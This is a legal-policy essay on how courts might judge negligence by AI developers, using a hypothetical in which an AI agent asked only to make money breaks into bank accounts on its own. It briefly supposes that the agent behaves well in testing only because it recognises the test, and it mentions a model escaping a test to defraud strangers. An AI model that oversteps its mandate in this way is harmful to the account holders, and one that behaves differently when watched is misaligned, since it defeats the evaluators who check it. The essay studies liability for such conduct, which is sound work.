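X-rays are a good precedent for trusting juries with unfamiliar evidence. As Hurwitz and Lu (2026) recount in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and American courts were admitting X-ray images by 1897. Doctors objected that jurors would put too much trust in images whose limits they couldn't judge. The courts replied that without the images, jurors would decide the same cases on worse evidence. They required proof that an image was authentic and an expert to explain it, then let the jury decide how much weight to give it. Surgeons soon began taking X-rays in difficult cases, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

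The comparison with AI is imperfect. Doctors already knew a great deal about bones when X-rays were discovered in 1895, but experts who have a model's evaluation score may still disagree about whether it would do with a real bank what it did in the test.

Aviation is an awkward precedent because the long record of courts judging its safety comes mostly from a later period, when engineers had accumulated decades of accident reports and agreed standards. When aircraft were new and hard to control, the American Law Institute's influential 1938 summary of tort law classed flying as "ultrahazardous", which meant strict liability. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) uses this history to argue that strict liability is also the right rule for AI in the short term.

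### Comparing precautions

Defenders of ordinary trials can answer that a court does not have to settle the scientific questions. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire. The jury could find him negligent without knowing why damp hay heats up, as long as they knew that the danger was serious, that he had been told of it and that he could have moved the hay.

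Judge Learned Hand put this kind of comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand said this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so lawyers and economists usually compare the burden with the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss:

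B < (reduction in P) × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that the company in the bank case could have run another month of tests for $2 million, and that its agent had a 1 percent chance of causing a mass break-in that would cost $1 billion. The tests had a 50 percent chance of exposing the behaviour, and engineers would then have had an 80 percent chance of fixing it. Testing would therefore have cut the probability of harm by 1 percent × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 percentage points, for an expected saving of $4 million. That is twice the cost of the tests, so reasonable care required them.

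Now suppose the experts agree on everything except the original risk. The company's expert puts it at 0.25 percent and the account holders' expert at 2.5 percent.

| Original risk | Reduction from testing | Expected saving | Did reasonable care require $2 million of tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.1 points | $1 million | No |
| 1% | 0.4 points | $4 million | Yes |
| 2.5% | 1 point | $10 million | Yes |

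The jury only needs to decide whether the tests would have cut the risk by more than 0.2 points, the level above which they are worth their cost. If both experts had put the reduction above that level, their disagreement would not have mattered. Many real cases are probably this easy to decide, because the missing precaution was either very cheap or plainly useless. Here one estimate is above the level and the other is below it, so the verdict depends on which expert the jury believes. Neither expert can estimate the original risk from a long record of similar accidents, as an insurer can for car crashes. If the jury finds the two experts equally convincing, the account holders lose.

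Trial judges rarely read the formula to jurors. They usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors may answer without any numbers. This spares them some false precision, but it makes it hard to tell afterwards which technical claim they accepted.

### Internal documents and published promises

Cross-examination can narrow a disagreement between experts, especially when the lawyers have the company's documents. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial. If the company's staff estimated the risk of break-ins at 2 percent in an internal memo, its expert will have trouble defending 0.25 percent to a jury. Jurors would find an engineer's email asking for another month of tests even easier to understand. Psychologists have run experiments on how well jurors and judges use such material.

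Ramakrishnan expects that people harmed by egregious model behaviour will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. His early support is a Florida federal judge's refusal in 2025 to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. This support is weak, because a judge at that stage assumes the claimant's allegations are true and does not examine the evidence. The parties reached a settlement, reported in January 2026, so no court tested the evidence at trial.

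Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer may avoid investigating a risk, or avoid writing down what it finds, because the record could help a claimant later. They suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or make such work count as evidence of care. Under the present rules, a company that never checked how often its agent broke into accounts would have no damaging memo to hand over. Its lawyers would have to explain why nobody checked, which may be embarrassing, but the account holders' expert would have much less evidence.

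Another comparison is how courts treat industry standards. Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 reported US cases in which courts discussed standards, on products from ladders to forklifts. Courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive proof of care, and they rarely treated a violation alone as enough to prove negligence. They usually admitted the standard as one piece of evidence and asked what a party wanted to prove with it. The cases are a sample found by keyword search, and Hurwitz and Lu disclose that ChatGPT produced the first draft of their analysis. Still, their main finding matches what American law students learn in their first year.

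Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat early AI standards the same way. Most of these standards describe how a company should manage risk, and few specify a test that a model must pass. An expert could use them to explain what a competent safety process looks like and show where the developer's process fell short. Merely listing the standards will not help much, since judges have excluded experts who named a standard without applying it to the facts.

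A developer's published commitments may be more useful than any outside standard. Suppose the company had promised to test every new agent on realistic copies of banking websites before release. The promise would be evidence that the company thought such tests feasible and worth the cost, so the account holders' expert would not have to prove that they are good science. The company's records would show whether it ran them. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts accept a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence when the departure increased the risk. But a broken promise does not automatically create a legal duty. Courts usually also want proof that someone relied on the promise or that breaking it increased the danger.

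If a developer makes few safety commitments, claimants have little to measure its conduct against. California and New York now require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, as Ramakrishnan notes, but the companies still largely choose what to put in them.

### Judging old tests by new knowledge

Case-by-case judgment is attractive when technology changes quickly. A regulator has to rewrite its rules before the next accident, whereas a court can wait until after the accident and ask what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge and tools of the time.

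Courts already have some practice at limiting how later knowledge is used as evidence. In one Mississippi case that Hurwitz and Lu describe, the claimant used an engineering standard published in 1975 to show what the industry knew in 1974. The court held that publication did not prove the industry had that knowledge even a year earlier. A federal appeals court allowed a later standard in a case about a lifting platform because the claimants used it to show that a more stable design had been feasible. In an AI trial, a test invented after the agent's release could similarly help show what was possible, but not what the developer should have known. Jurors would have to keep those two uses separate, and developers update their models so often that the problem would arise in almost every case.

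The delay is harder to manage. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that several years, sometimes decades, can pass between a claim and a final judgment. A verdict in 2030 on an agent released in 2026 would compensate the account holders, but developers would be learning about the adequacy of tests that most of them had probably abandoned.

### Reaching the jury without an expert

Ramakrishnan's proposed "behavioral malfunction" doctrine would reduce the need for expert evidence in some cases. A claimant could reach the jury by proving that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence that the developer was careless. The flaw might be conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, that breaches society's clear safety expectations, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions.

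The idea extends an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur*. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what had gone wrong, but the court let him recover damages because barrels do not normally fall out of windows when handled carefully. Under Ramakrishnan's milder version, the jury in the bank case could infer carelessness from the break-ins but would not have to. Under a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, much like a company relying on the adequate-procedures defence.

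This would save claimants money and improve their position in settlement talks, but courts would still hear experts, because the company would call its own to show how thoroughly it had tested. The inference is also weaker for AI than for barrels, because people know from experience that careful workers rarely drop barrels on pedestrians, and nobody has comparable experience of careful AI developers. Choi argues that even competent work on AI models can be expected to lead to harmful outcomes. If Choi is right, a break-in alone is weak evidence that the developer was careless.

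*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture, meaning its built-in safeguards, as a proxy for the standard of care. That could direct attention to something more concrete than the developer's state of mind, but a jury would need experts to explain the safeguards.

### Should accepted practice decide the case?

People who trust ordinary courts with these cases still disagree about how much weight a court should give to what other developers do. The usual American answer comes from *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand's 1932 decision about tugs that, like most others, had no working radio receivers. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. Some earlier cases had treated an industry's custom as decisive, but Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"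 in adopting a useful device.

The court needed little technical knowledge to reach that conclusion, because receivers were cheap and other tugs had used them to avoid the storm. In the bank case, the equivalent would be evidence that a rival had run the missing test at modest cost and caught the same fault. If no developer had ever run such a test, the account holders' expert would have to persuade the jury that it would have worked.

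Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues for a standard based on accepted practice. US courts already apply one to doctors and lawyers. The jury asks whether the professional departed from the customs of the field and may not ask whether those customs are reasonable. Experts normally have to testify about the custom, unless the mistake is obvious to anyone. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought also meets the standard.

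In *AI Malpractice*, Choi argues that the professional standard should apply to an occupation that meets three conditions. Its practitioners must rely heavily on judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes must be unavoidable even with competent work, and society must need the service anyway. Without this standard, jurors would too easily blame a surgeon for every death. AI development seems to meet the second condition. On the first, Choi finds that developers choose many training settings by trial and error and that AI testing is "not yet a mature science", but he sees more hope of agreed methods than in ordinary software. In 2024 he thought AI was not yet essential to society, so he preferred strict liability for the time being. Later, he would apply the professional standard where experts still disagreed and ordinary reasonable care where they agreed.

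Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, is somewhat more favourable to the professional standard. He writes that it "arguably" suits AI better because practices are changing quickly and a single standard of reasonableness would be hard to define. He adds that it would make AI experts state in court what their industry's customs are.

Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will agree. Doctors need a licence and can lose it, so patients have some protection besides lawsuits. AI engineers have no licensing body, which gives courts less reason to defer to them. Choi replies in effect that this gets the history backwards, since courts developed the rule when medicine was a divided profession of low prestige. He may be right about the rule's origins, but a judge deciding whether to extend it can still reasonably ask who else would discipline a careless engineer.

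In the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke his hips during electric shock treatment given without a muscle relaxant or physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about whether either was advisable. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted as proper by "a responsible body of medical men", even if others would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital. Courts have since applied the test to other skilled professions, though it's unclear whether AI development would count as one.

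In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a limit, holding that a judge need not accept a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis, for instance because its holders never weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely. In that case, a two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called her about his breathing. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable, and the boy's family lost.

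| Test | What the court asks | Likely result if every developer tests poorly |
|---|---|---|
| *The T.J. Hooper* | Would a reasonable developer have done more than its rivals? | Liable, if the claimant can show that something better was available |
| US professional standard | Did the developer follow an accepted practice, even a minority one? | Not liable, unless the practice was obviously unacceptable |
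| *Bolam* with *Bolitho* | Does a responsible body of specialists accept the practice, and can they defend it logically? | Not liable, unless their reasoning fails |

### When the whole industry's practice is immature

If a custom exists, the professional standard requires the least technical judgment from a court. The jury must determine, as a question of fact, what competent developers do, and can leave the merits to them. *Bolitho* requires somewhat more, because the judge must follow the experts' reasoning closely enough to notice a serious flaw. *The T.J. Hooper* can require the most, since the court may have to decide that nearly everyone in the field is wrong.

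AI testing probably lacks customs that deserve this deference. Hurwitz and Lu point out that custom is valuable largely because it reflects what an industry has learned over time, and a new industry has learned very little. A handful of companies may also set the practice for everyone, and the experts who testified about it would often have worked for those companies or have close ties to them. A court that deferred to such a custom would nearly be letting developers set their own legal duty, which they could lower by all testing less. Choi's exception for obviously unacceptable practices would apply to a company that ran no tests, but probably not to one that ran the same inadequate tests as its rivals.

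In English law, how far a common practice protects an employer has long depended on experience with that practice. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the judge said that an employer may follow a general practice that has lasted a substantial time without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be bad. Where knowledge is still developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date. That rule would give little protection to a company that relied on a year-old method of testing agents in an industry that has already had serious break-ins.

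*The T.J. Hooper* suits an immature industry better in principle, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Choi notes that reasonable care would not normally require a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice, so the account holders could lose because nobody had yet shown that better tests worked. But the company could have taken other precautions, such as blocking the agent from banking sites, requiring a person to approve each login, or releasing it to a few hundred users first. A jury can weigh the burden of those steps against the danger without deciding which evaluation method is best, and a developer that admits its tests are unreliable has more reason to take such precautions. Some people, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, think juries should not decide how cautiously a company releases a new technology.

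## The view that courts need experts of their own

Others would leave the verdict with the judge or jury but think the court also needs a specialist who works for neither party, so that it doesn't rely on the parties for all its technical knowledge.

A lawyer who needs a party expert can call ten specialists and hire the one whose opinion helps most. This can mislead a court even if every expert is honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that twenty specialists could testify in the bank case about the chance that another month of testing would have exposed the break-ins. Eighteen put the chance between 40 and 60 percent, one puts it at 5 percent, and one at 95 percent. The company hires the specialist who puts it at 5 percent, the account holders hire the one who puts it at 95 percent, and the jury never hears from the other eighteen. The jury would hear the same two opinions if the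 field were evenly split, with ten specialists at each extreme.

The difference could decide the case. On the earlier figures, with an original risk of 1 percent, the tests were worth their $2 million cost if they had more than a 25 percent chance of exposing the behaviour. All eighteen specialists in the middle would put the chance above 25 percent, but a jury that heard only the extremes and couldn't choose between them would have to find for the company.

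Sidak's *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013) describes a similar problem with economists. Jurors struggle to tell which one to believe, and judges struggle to tell whether a method is rigorous enough to admit. Sidak recommends that courts appoint neutral experts, and he had served as one himself, advising Judge Richard Posner on damages. Interviewed for Cecil and Willging's *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), one federal judge called the "swearing contests" between party experts "a national disgrace".

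A neutral expert only partly solves the problem, because a judge who cannot choose between two experts may also be unable to spot the neutral expert's mistakes. The parties' ability to check that expert's work is therefore very important.

### Experts, advisers and masters in US courts

*Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to appoint an expert, either at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The expert reports any findings to the parties, who can question the expert under oath before trial and again in court. The parties can still call their own experts. The judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. Some states are more restrictive. Tennessee's *Rule 706*, for example, generally bars a judge from choosing an expert on an issue that a jury will decide.

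A technical adviser privately teaches the judge the terms and concepts in the evidence, without becoming a witness. Judges appoint advisers under their general power to manage a case, and no detailed rule governs what an adviser may do. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court approved of using an adviser as a "sounding board" but said such appointments should be very rare.

A special master handles a defined task and reports back to the judge. In the bank case, a master could supervise the handover of the agent's logs and settle arguments about which ones the company may withhold. Unless the parties consent, a master cannot make findings on facts that a jury will decide.

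### Joint experts and assessors in England

Since 1999, English civil courts have been able to order the parties to share a single joint expert. This saves money on routine matters such as the value of a house. Under the court's practice direction, judges should consider whether the subject is settled or one on which experts are likely to differ, and AI testing is clearly the latter. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal said that a party with more than fanciful doubts about a joint report should normally be able to get a second opinion.

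Section 70 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 allows the High Court to hear a case with the help of assessors, and rule 35.15 of the Civil Procedure Rules sets out what they do. Admiralty judges have the most experience of using them. In collision cases, senior mariners may sit with the judge and advise on what a competent sailor would have done. The parties then don't normally call their own experts on seamanship. They can object to an assessor's appointment but cannot question the assessor. In *The Bow Spring* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that judges should disclose the assessors' advice so that the lawyers can respond.

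An AI specialist could sit with a judge as nautical assessors do. But a nautical assessor can usually report what the profession accepts, because mariners share collision regulations and long experience. An AI assessor might often have only a personal opinion, and nobody could cross-examine the assessor about it.

Judges can also keep the party experts but hear them together, a practice called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing", which English courts borrowed from Australia. The experts first meet and list where they agree and disagree. At trial they take the oath together, and the judge leads them through the disagreements, letting each respond to the other before the lawyers ask questions. In the bank case, the judge might soon find that both experts accept the test results and differ only about how closely the imitation bank resembled a real one. The judge still wouldn't learn how many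 other specialists share each view.

### The court's expert in France and Germany

In France and Germany, technical evidence normally comes from an expert chosen by the court. A French civil judge often picks someone from an official list, sets the questions and orders a party to pay a deposit. The parties attend the expert's meetings and send written comments, which the expert must take into account. Before suing, a claimant can ask for an expert to find out what happened. This would suit account holders who have little more than their bank statements. German judges direct the expert's work similarly, and the parties can insist on questioning the expert in court. The judge does not have to accept the report in either country.

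| Device | Who chooses | Who pays in a civil case | Can the parties question the expert? | Available in a criminal jury trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 706 expert (US) | Judge, who may ask the parties for names | Usually the parties, in shares the judge sets | Yes, before and during trial | Yes, at public expense |
| Technical adviser (US) | Judge | Usually the parties | Only if the judge arranges it | Only to advise the judge |
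| Special master (US) | Judge | Usually the parties | They can object to the master's findings | No, the rule is for civil cases |
| Single joint expert (England) | The parties, or the judge if they disagree | The parties jointly | In writing, and at trial if the judge agrees | Only to share an expert among defendants |
| Assessor (England) | Judge, after hearing objections | Usually the loser, as part of the costs | No | No |
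| Concurrent evidence (England) | Each party chooses its own expert | Each party, though the loser usually repays the winner | Yes | The criminal rules do not provide for it |
| Court expert (France and Germany) | Judge | A party pays in advance, and usually the loser in the end | Yes, mostly in writing in France | In France, for the gravest crimes; Germany has no juries |

### Why American judges rarely appoint an expert

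For the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, Cecil and Willging wrote to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of those had done so once. Yet 87 percent of the judges who answered a second question thought such an expert could be helpful in some cases.

The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty thought an appointment was suitable only for unusual cases, and 39 mentioned respect for a system in which the parties present the evidence. Fourteen doubted that they could find a neutral person. Another common answer was that it was hard to get the expert paid, since lawyers don't like asking clients to pay for an expert who may destroy their case. Judges also often learned too late that they needed help. The parties seldom warned them, and the judge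 was the first to suggest an appointment in 54 of 61 cases.

The survey began in 1988, so it cannot show how often judges appoint experts now, but the obstacles it identified mostly remain. Under Rule 706, the parties still have to pay the expert's fee in most civil cases, and in the bank case the account holders might be unable to afford their share. The judge could order the company to pay all or most of the fee at first and divide it differently after the verdict.

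One judge described a case with a useful parallel to AI testing. Opponents of a new school for children with multiple disabilities said that the site lay on an earthquake fault. Excellent geologists on both sides contradicted one another, and the school's side had refused to allow tests that might have settled the matter. After the trial, the judge could have ruled that the opponents had failed to prove their case, but he reopened it and appointed an expert, whose most valuable contribution was to get the site tested. The court ordered the specific tests the expert recommended, the results ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead.

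### The breast implant panel

The most ambitious American experiment with neutral experts concerned silicone breast implants. About 27,000 lawsuits eventually came before Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who managed their pretrial stages together. The claimants said silicone caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. One manufacturer suggested a neutral panel in 1994, but Pointer declined. In 1996 the claimants' lawyers asked for one, partly because they feared panels in other courts would lead judges to exclude their experts.

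*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes how hard it was to find the members. Six people spoke to hundreds of scientists over about six months and spent half their time checking for conflicts of interest. They rejected anyone who had done research on the implants or taken a public position on them. Pointer appointed the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell, each of whom had refused at least once.

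Pointer asked them how far existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused or worsened the diseases. They were to review published work, without running experiments or examining patients. He also asked whether their profession would regard contrary opinions from other specialists as "legitimate and responsible disagreement".

In November 1998 the panel reported finding no good evidence of a link. Lawyers questioned the members in February 1999 and again over eight days that April. The court recorded the April sessions on video so that judges around the country could use the testimony in later trials.

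The process took about three years. The panel cost $940,000; the federal courts paid $734,000 and the parties paid the rest. The parties also paid almost $1.2 million for lawyers to represent the panel members, who had little experience of litigation. Editing the videos had cost another $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total was about $2.3 million, or roughly $84 for each lawsuit. That is very little per lawsuit for mass litigation, but a total of $2.3 million would be prohibitive in a dispute over one person's emptied bank account.

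The report seems to have reduced what manufacturers paid to settle claims about these diseases, though Hooper and colleagues could not isolate its effect because cases were settling throughout. Several courts cited it when they excluded experts who blamed implants for these diseases. In one case the judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence. Independent scientific reviews agreed with the panel.

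Judge Robert Jones ran a quicker version in Oregon for about 70 implant lawsuits. He appointed four technical advisers to help him decide whether to admit the claimants' experts, a process he called unique in federal practice in his ruling in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996). The advisers heard the party experts over four days, wrote separate reports and answered the lawyers' questions. The process took about four months and cost $76,000, including the fees of a special master who helped find the advisers. Reviewing other people's opinions for one judge was a smaller task than preparing testimony for trials across the country.

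### How a panel could work in the bank case

No court appears to have appointed a panel to examine an AI developer's safety procedures. A judge who wanted one could adapt Pointer's instructions and ask:

- Do the company's test results hold up when someone else repeats the tests?
- How likely is it that another month of testing, using methods available before release, would have exposed the break-ins?
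- Which safeguards could the company have added by then, and how much would they have cost in money and lost usefulness?
- How widely could competent specialists disagree about each answer?

The judge would not ask the panel whether the company was careless.

Unlike Pointer's panel, this panel would have to run experiments, as in the school case. It would need the version of the model that the company released, with the same tools and instructions, and would first repeat the company's tests. If the results matched, it could run the tests many more times to find out whether the company had stopped too early.

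Suppose the agent breaks into an account in one test run out of every thousand, and the company did 200 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one break-in is:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

With 3,000 runs the chance rises to about 95 percent. The panel could therefore tell the court that the company's clean result meant little and that a longer test would probably have caught the fault. It would also have to estimate whether 3,000 runs were practical within a month at the time.

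More runs wouldn't help if the agent behaved well only because it recognised the test. The panel could build a more realistic imitation of a bank, remove clues such as obviously fake names, and compare the results. It could then add a proposed safeguard, such as human approval for every login, and count the break-ins the safeguard prevented and the legitimate tasks it interrupted.

The panel would know exactly how the agent had misbehaved, so it could easily design a test that catches the fault. A fair procedure would have the panel list the tests a careful developer could have chosen before release, citing research from that time. The parties would comment on the list before anyone ran the tests.

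In the breast implant litigation, Pointer told his panel to use the standards of proof of their own fields, and one claimants' lawyer objected that scientists require more certainty than a civil court does. The same difference could mislead jurors in an AI case. If a panel wrote that there was "no established evidence" that longer testing would have worked, jurors might think it had found longer testing useless. An estimate, such as a 30 to 60 percent chance that longer testing would have worked, would be more helpful if the panel gave reasons for the range.

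Both sides would then question the members. Pointer surprised some members of his panel by ruling that they had to disclose their working notes, even those in the margins of articles. An AI panel should expect the same and keep every test log, including logs from tests that failed. The parties could then rerun the panel's tests and challenge its work.

### Influence, hidden bias and private advice

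Many lawyers fear that jurors will do whatever the court's expert recommends. The drafters of Rule 706 acknowledged that such experts can acquire "an aura of infallibility". Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved consistently with the expert's advice, and only two of 58 said it had not. In one case about working conditions, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers, and the jury followed the doctor's finding on every one.

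These figures don't prove that jurors deferred too much. Judges had usually appointed an expert because the other evidence was missing or evenly balanced, so one more credible opinion was likely to decide the issue. The expert may also have been right. Cecil and Willging note that psychologists running controlled experiments had not found that people defer more to court-appointed experts. A judge can hide from jurors who appointed the expert, but they would then miss a good reason to trust that expert more than one paid by a party.

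Neutral experts can also have interests of their own. Shortly before the breast implant panel's final testimony, claimants' lawyers accused Tugwell of undisclosed contacts with Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the manufacturers. The company replied that the contacts were minimal and concerned arthritis treatments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*. Hooper and colleagues report that a panel member had asked a manufacturer to help fund a conference on an unrelated subject. Pointer found the member's work unbiased and blamed unclear instructions for the failure to disclose, but he let the claimants' lawyers question the member at length about it.

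Courts can reduce this risk with better screening. One candidate for the panel said by phone that he had no conflicts. When the selectors sent him a form to sign, he revealed that a manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum to testify six months earlier. But strict screening also excludes expertise, because the people who know most about a subject have often worked on it or taken a position. That loss would be especially serious in AI safety, where few specialists are independent of developers.

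Private advice to the judge is harder to defend, because the losing side may never learn what persuaded the court. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether they had spoken to their expert without the parties present. More than half of those who answered had done so, although many discussed only practical arrangements. One judge had the expert sit beside him through a long trial, and they discussed the evidence during breaks. The parties had agreed to this, but nobody told them what the judge and the expert had said.

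Judges can benefit from an adviser without this secrecy. Another judge kept a record of each conversation and gave it to the parties. Jones required written reports from his advisers and let the lawyers question them. His epidemiologist thought the claimants' experts in that field had generally used sound methods, but Jones excluded their evidence on other grounds. The claimants' lawyers could see this disagreement and criticise it, which they couldn't have done if the adviser had spoken to Jones in private.

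Delay is a serious objection to appointing a panel in a field where developers release new models every few months. The panel in the breast implant litigation took three years, though most of its members thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish in one. A panel on AI safety could perhaps work faster if it had only one model and four questions to consider. It would still be too slow to help account holders who needed their money back that month. A judge should reserve panels for cases where the technical dispute is likely to decide the outcome or where many claimants can share the answer.

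### When specialists disagree

A single neutral expert can mislead a jury as badly as two party experts. If half of a field thinks the company's tests were useless and half thinks they were adequate, a judge who appoints one specialist is in effect choosing between the two views at random, and the jury takes the chosen one as the view of science. A single neutral expert would probably have given a fair impression in the earlier example, where eighteen of twenty specialists were near the middle, but the judge can't know in advance whether a field is split or mostly agrees.

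A panel is safer than a single expert, but it can also hide a split in the field. If a judge picks three specialists at random from an evenly divided field, all three will still agree one time in four. Pointer's panel gave less protection than its size suggests, because it had only one member from each discipline and each wrote a separate chapter. A second epidemiologist might have disagreed with the first. Pointer had invited the selectors to nominate up to three people per discipline, but they decided that one was enough.

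His question about legitimate disagreement is the best remedy in the record, though some of the manufacturers' lawyers thought its wording unclear. A panel of AI specialists could go further by surveying other specialists anonymously and reporting the spread of their answers. Neutral experts work better alongside party experts than in place of them, because the account holders' expert would have every reason to point out a respectable view that the panel had ignored.

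### Proposals for AI cases

Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* suggests modest changes that need no new court. AI professional bodies could keep a list of independent specialists for judges to consult, and judges could hold tutorials on the technology before ruling on it. A list would save some of the months that Pointer's selectors spent on the telephone, if someone kept its conflict checks up to date. The proposal also calls for limits on what technical advisers may review, so that the advisers don't inadvertently decide cases.

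In *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposes "blue ribbon" juries of people with relevant knowledge. He cites old precedents, such as a jury of cooks and fishmongers that tried a seller of bad food in 1394, as well as a 1987 Delaware law that still lets judges order a special jury in a complex civil case. He also relies on a 1980 federal appeals decision that the constitutional right to a civil jury may give way when a case is too complex for jurors to decide rationally. Few courts have formally followed that decision.

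Specialist jurors would understand more of the evidence, but nobody could cross-examine them about what they already believed. A juror who had worked on agent testing might tell the others that the company's methods were normal, and the account holders would have no chance to reply. If a neutral expert gave the same opinion in open court, the expert would have to defend it under questioning from both sides.

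The most detailed recent proposal comes from Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado. *Law at the speed of innovation* (Dominguez Braswell, 2025) suggests a specialised AI tribunal, as an idea to consider rather than a finished plan. In one version, ordinary courts would send the tribunal technical questions and receive non-binding answers. This resembles a permanent version of Pointer's panel. Courts would not have to recruit and screen new members for each case, and the tribunal could learn from earlier cases. But its members might become attached to their earlier answers, so the parties would need a right to question them.

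In another version, the tribunal would decide private disputes when both sides agreed to use it. A developer might welcome that, but account holders with a sympathetic story would have little reason to give up a jury. Dominguez Braswell's third model is the US commission that hears employers' challenges to workplace safety citations. Its judges decide cases brought by a government department, so an AI version would first need a regulator to set rules and accuse developers of breaking them.

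## The view that the technical judgment should be taken away from courts

A neutral expert or a specialist tribunal would still help to answer the usual question of whether the developer took reasonable care, but some writers think courts answer it so badly that they should stop asking it. One proposal would have licensed specialists check the developer in advance and courts give their certificate legal force. Another would make the developer pay for the harm however careful it was, so that nobody has to judge its testing.

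### Dean Ball's objection to judges and juries

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that unless legislators act, the first substantive standards for AI development will probably come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic". Chance would determine both who set the standards and what they covered, because the standards would depend on the facts of whichever disputes came to trial. A verdict in the bank case might become the best-known ruling on how long to test an agent, even if the facts were too unusual to make it a good guide for other products. Ball also fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by well over a month in their competition with China.

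He was blunter in replies to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, writing that leaving highly technical decisions to "random judges and juries" was "no way to run a civilization". In another exchange he said the empirical answer to how well suited they are is "not very", but he cited no studies there.

Several of his other complaints are good reasons to want fewer lawsuits, but they would apply just as much if every juror were an expert in machine learning. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Few cases reach trial, so companies get little guidance from them. Only about half of the money paid in US tort cases goes to the injured people, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme that compensates people harmed by vaccines.

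Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI. Fathom shares his doubts about jurors and also objects that verdicts come too late to guide other developers. It wants experts to set the standard of care in advance and keep updating it.

Ball's proposal is narrower than his rhetoric suggests, because it covers only harm from customers misusing a model. He compares AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue merely because the fraudster used a phone. But he accepts that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, the company could be liable and probably should be. The user in the bank case asked the agent only to make money, and the agent broke into the accounts on its own. The developer could argue that such a vague instruction was misuse, but it would probably lose that argument, and a jury would still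 judge its testing.

### Certificates from licensed verifiers

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private verifiers, each with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Every verifier would publish its own safety standards, and a developer could choose a verifier or stay outside the system. The chosen verifier would audit the developer once a year and certify that it met the standards. The certificate would protect the developer from tort claims over misuse by others. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the verifier withdrew the certificate.

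Developers might all choose the most lenient verifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. It may be too blunt to work, since a commission would hesitate to punish several careful companies for another company's carelessness.

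Fathom, which hoped to become a verifier itself, sponsored a California bill, SB 813, that would have put a version of this into law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of March 2025, under which a certificate would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The committee's staff objected that the defence would also protect other companies that used the certified product. A taxi firm could notice serious faults in certified self-driving software, send its cars out anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed.

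In April 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful until the claimant introduced admissible evidence that it had not. The change would have made little difference in the bank case. The account holders need an expert to prove negligence anyway, and once the judge admitted the expert's opinion that the tests were too short, the presumption would probably no longer have applied. The main dispute would have been over whether to admit that opinion, which the judge would have decided under the *Sargon* test.

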